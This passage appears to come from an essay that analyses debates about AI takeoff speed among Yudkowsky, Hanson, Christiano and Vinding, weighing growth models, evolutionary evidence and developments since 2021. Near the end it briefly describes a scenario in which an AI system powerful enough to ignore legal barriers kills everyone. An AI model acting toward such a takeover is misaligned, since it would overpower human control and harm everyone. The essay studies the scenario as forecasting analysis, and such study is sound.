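Yudkowsky objects that people with essentially the same brains made all the technological progress in the historical record. They built better tools but couldn't use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could do the equivalent, so he expects it to grow much faster than anything in the record.

He uses Moore's law to illustrate the problem. Suppose the engineers who design chips were computer programs that thought a million times as fast as people. They could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be strange if the next generation of chips still took them 18 months. Chips improved at a regular pace because engineers of a certain speed were working on a problem of a certain difficulty, so faster engineers should change the pace. How much it changes depends on factories and experiments, which wouldn't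 run a million times as fast.

Economists call this kind of objection the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. A pattern in past data may not last if the behaviour that produced it changes. For example, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher. But when the American central bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher prices, and the relationship shifted.

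Hanson answered that people who reason from the details of their own case make worse forecasts than people who look at similar past cases. For example, someone who wants to know when they will finish their Christmas shopping should ask when they finished last year. He also wanted new concepts to work on familiar problems before people applied them to unfamiliar ones. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things", he wrote in a post that Yudkowsky quotes.

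People disagree about which past cases AI resembles. Kurzweil used Moore's law, and Hanson used the beginnings of farming and industry. Someone in an online discussion used earlier beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which came true. Yudkowsky takes this disagreement as a sign that AI is too unlike any of these cases for such comparisons to work.

The research equation partly satisfies both Yudkowsky and Hanson. It is the kind of causal model Yudkowsky asks for, because it separates research effort from the difficulty of finding ideas, and researchers can estimate it from data, as Hanson would want. Yudkowsky's objection therefore weakens forecasts that extrapolate from past growth rates, such as Hanson's, more than it weakens models of AI doing research.

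One part of the objection still applies to the research equation, which treats better AI as more researchers. Yudkowsky thinks that extra minds add less than faster or larger ones, and that better-designed minds add the most. No number of chimpanzees could do a physicist's work. In reply to a draft of the paper, Hanson said that leaving such effects out of a model doesn't mean he considers them negligible. If these effects are large, both Hanson's forecasts and the research equation understate how fast AI could improve.

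### Intelligence in a mind and in an economy

The philosopher Magnus Vinding draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, that human brains did not change. He distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence". One is an individual's cognitive ability, roughly what an IQ test measures. The other is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, such as sending a spacecraft to the Moon, which no individual can do alone.

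In Vinding's view, the second kind comes from a whole economy of tools, institutions and people. Human brains 20,000 years ago were about as large as today's, and in some groups perhaps 15% to 20% larger, yet economic growth was close to zero. Everything around the brains has changed since then. If all combustion engines had vanished in 1950, growth would have stopped until people rebuilt them, however clever those people were. He therefore sees cognitive ability as one bottleneck among many and expects AI to overcome it gradually, over decades or even centuries, without an explosion.

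The historical record can't settle this disagreement. It shows that an economy can grow enormously without better brains, but we can't estimate from it what better brains would have added, because it contains no cases in which people had them.

Vinding's evidence from computers is more relevant. Computers have been vastly better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet growth in world output fell from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. This counts against the idea that superhuman ability at any one mental task speeds up the economy. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly all mental tasks, because people still had to do the work those computers couldn't. If AI took over most research and growth still didn't rise for many years, Vinding's view would look much stronger.

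### What the growth of human brains suggests

Yudkowsky prefers to learn about intelligence from natural selection, the one process known to have increased it. Natural selection produced human brains about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. In the fossil record, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took nowhere near ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It should have taken about that long if each improvement had been ten times harder to find than the last.

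He finds a second clue in how much energy brains use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking no longer helped much, selection would favor keeping energy use at the lower level, and brains would shrink as they became more efficient. Over most of human evolution they grew instead, so the benefits of better thinking must have continued to outweigh the extra energy it required.

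Yudkowsky then supposes that the mind improves itself. Natural selection applied roughly constant pressure from outside, whereas an AI system would apply more as it got better. He expects any such system either to stall or to start growing rapidly, with only a narrow range in between.

The research equation implies a less dramatic result. Brain size rose over time in a straight line or somewhat faster, and Yudkowsky thinks stronger selection for intelligence could explain any acceleration. If steady effort adds the same amount each year, β = 1. If AI supplies the effort and λ is also 1, *B* is zero and growth is exponential, which is the border between fading and exploding.

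But brain size may understate the gains. Yudkowsky believes that in many ways people get more than four times as much out of their intelligence as chimpanzees do. If capability rose with the square of brain size, β and *B* would both be a half, which implies clearly hyperbolic growth. The fossils therefore can't show whether growth was hyperbolic without a way to convert brain volume into capability, and nobody has a good one.

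Some of the human advantage may also be impossible to repeat, because language lets people build on each other's discoveries and a species can gain that ability only once. Yudkowsky accepts that humans have crossed thresholds of this kind but doubts that such a young species has crossed all of them. AI systems that could copy themselves and transfer skills directly might cross another.

This argument is the best case for taking evolution seriously, but estimates of λ and β from AI research itself deserve more weight. Although the researchers were human, these estimates come from the field in question, and they put progress close to the threshold rather than far above it.

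### A slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano took over as the main defender of gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the world, so the extremely powerful one would arrive in a world that was already changing fast.

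Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement when he and Yudkowsky debated the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier system could probably have done it in a month, and would have done so first. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as productive as they were, long before it could double its abilities in ten seconds.

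For example, suppose that people do one unit of research a year and AI does an eighth of a unit, doubling every year. Total research then grows by 11% in the first year, followed by 20%, 33%, 50% and 67%. The growth rate rises quickly around the fourth year, when AI does as much research as people, but no single year departs from the trend.

Christiano also expects big leaps mainly in fields where people have spent little money, because the easy improvements are still there. He attributes the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, to a large laboratory entering a field previously led by individual programmers. Powerful AI would attract enormous investment before anyone built it, so a small group would be much less likely to make a big leap cheaply.

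Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions of a technology usually exist, but disputes that they have nearly the same effects. For example, no earlier cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and carried a tenth of its transactions. Investors can also put vast sums into a field and still miss the approach that matters. Spending on the Wright brothers' aeroplane was a tiny part of the world's spending on ways to travel.

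AI Impacts' survey of past technologies partly supports each of them. It found large breaks, but these were rare in measures of how well a product did its job, which is what most investors care about. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for AI that companies can sell than for an unusual prototype whose value nobody has recognised.

Yudkowsky's other objection is that feedback loops have thresholds. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average, but grows if each produces 1.001. A system that is mediocre at improving itself might therefore appear only days before one that is great at it.

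The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, is a good reason to distinguish crossing the threshold for growth from the speed of that growth. As Yudkowsky describes it, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, just over the threshold of one, and output doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If all the neutrons had come out at once, the same ratio would have doubled output every tenth of a second. Crossing the threshold didn't cause an explosion, and Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. For AI, the corresponding delay is the time between generations, and training a large model still takes months.

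### Humans and chimpanzees

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's position, starts with the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which is the hardest for him to explain. Humans became far more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years of the two lineages splitting, which was very fast compared with earlier evolution. Chimpanzees seem to be the slightly worse version of humans, but they didn't transform the world at all.

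Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and that an ability that isn't selected for can change suddenly as a side effect of something else. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so he expects them to find and exploit each gain in usefulness as it becomes available. On this view, the leap from chimpanzees to humans reflects what evolution selected for and is very little evidence about intelligence itself.

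Yudkowsky replies that human evolution tells us something about intelligence regardless of what it was selecting for. Brains that evolved for making handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be able to design nuclear power stations, and relatively few genetic changes separate them from chimpanzee brains. He concludes that there must be small changes to a mind that extend its abilities to a huge range of new tasks at once, and that AI developers could come across one.

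He is right that such changes are possible, but his reply doesn't show that developers would miss them until late. If a small change made AI much more general, companies looking for useful systems would have a strong incentive to find it early, while the rest of the system was still weak. Yudkowsky considers this plausible too, but thinks somebody could then run the new system with a hundred times more computing power and quickly reach something dangerous. The argument therefore depends on how much unused computing power and money would be available at that moment.

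The human leap was also less sudden for the people living through it. Modern human brains existed for tens of thousands of years before farming began, and output still grew extremely slowly for thousands of years after that. Ten thousand years is very short for evolution, as Yudkowsky says, but AI development happens on a different timescale.

Language models fit Christiano's account so far, since they became useful across many tasks while they were still much worse than people at most of them. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that such models learn shallow patterns and that a deeper kind of generality was still to come. It would be good evidence for his view if a new design suddenly mastered many tasks that its predecessors and competitors couldn't do. Steady improvement up to and beyond human level in most kinds of work would be evidence for Christiano's.

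### A leap in one laboratory and in the whole economy

The two sides often measure different things. Christiano looks at world output, while Yudkowsky looks at the capability of the best system in a single laboratory, and either can jump without the other.

Suppose a company produces 0.1% of world output and becomes ten times as productive overnight. World output rises by 0.9%, which is less than four months of normal growth. A statistician tracking world output might miss a change that the company's rivals would notice immediately.

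Even a lead that starts small can become enormous without any break in the curve. Yudkowsky considers a laboratory that is seven days ahead of its closest rival. If both follow the same hyperbola with *B* = 1 and share nothing, the leader's advantage grows like this:

| Days before the leader's singularity | Leader's capability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 365 | 1.02 times |
| 70 | 1.1 times |
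| 7 | 2 times |
| 1 | 8 times |

The leader is always seven days ahead. If capability grew exponentially, the leader's percentage lead in capability would also stay constant, at about 8% if capability doubled every two months. A minimum generation time would therefore limit the leader's advantage, and so would rivals who copied its improvements within a few days.

Laws and institutions can keep a leap in AI capability from showing up in output figures. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay came from approval. An AI system that designed one in an hour would hardly change when patients received it. He expected world output to stay on its old trend until an AI system powerful enough to ignore such barriers killed everyone. In that scenario, annual growth would never reach 30%, let alone 3,000%.

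The economy can also jump while the technology improves smoothly. Christiano thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI for AI research and then change their minds. The systems could have improved steadily in the meantime, but research would speed up suddenly once people started using them.

Smooth output figures therefore can't rule out a sudden advance inside a laboratory, and a jump in output doesn't prove that one happened. Output is still the right measure of how far AI has changed most people's lives, but it gives poor warning of what one company's best system is about to do.

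### What has happened since 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find something to bet on and mostly failed. Yudkowsky's firmest predictions were about the very end of AI development, and Christiano complained that Yudkowsky couldn't claim credit for surprising events he hadn't predicted. Their expectations did differ on a few points.

Christiano predicted investment well. He estimated that annual spending on AI research was around $10 billion in 2021 and expected it to grow to something like trillions. Yudkowsky found growth on that scale very hard to reconcile with his model. The largest American technology firms now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on capital investment. Not all of this is for AI, and capital spending isn't research spending, but the total is much closer to what Christiano expected.

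Coding tools also developed roughly as he expected. He predicted poor assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large speed-up in programming well before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Anthropic's engineers have reported a large speed-up, but it came through a series of models. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years, so this outcome is little evidence for or against his view.

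Christiano also expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. METR's time horizon rose from minutes to hours through repeated doublings over three years. There was no single leap, but the rise was arguably too fast to call slow.

METR's findings about Anthropic also give some support to Yudkowsky's prediction that progress would rise above its old trend once AI did the research. But AI has contributed to research for many months, and progress has neither stalled nor exploded, so the narrow border he described in 2013 between those outcomes looks wider than he expected, at least in calendar time.

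Christiano's prediction about world output is the weakest part of his case. He expected output to double over four years before it first doubled in one. A four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19% a year, and output is still growing at about 3%. If a one-year doubling began at the start of 2028, his prediction would hold only if output grew by more than 80% in 2027. He could easily still be right if the one-year doubling comes in the late 2030s. If it comes within the next two years, he could be right about how AI improves but wrong about how quickly it spreads through the economy.
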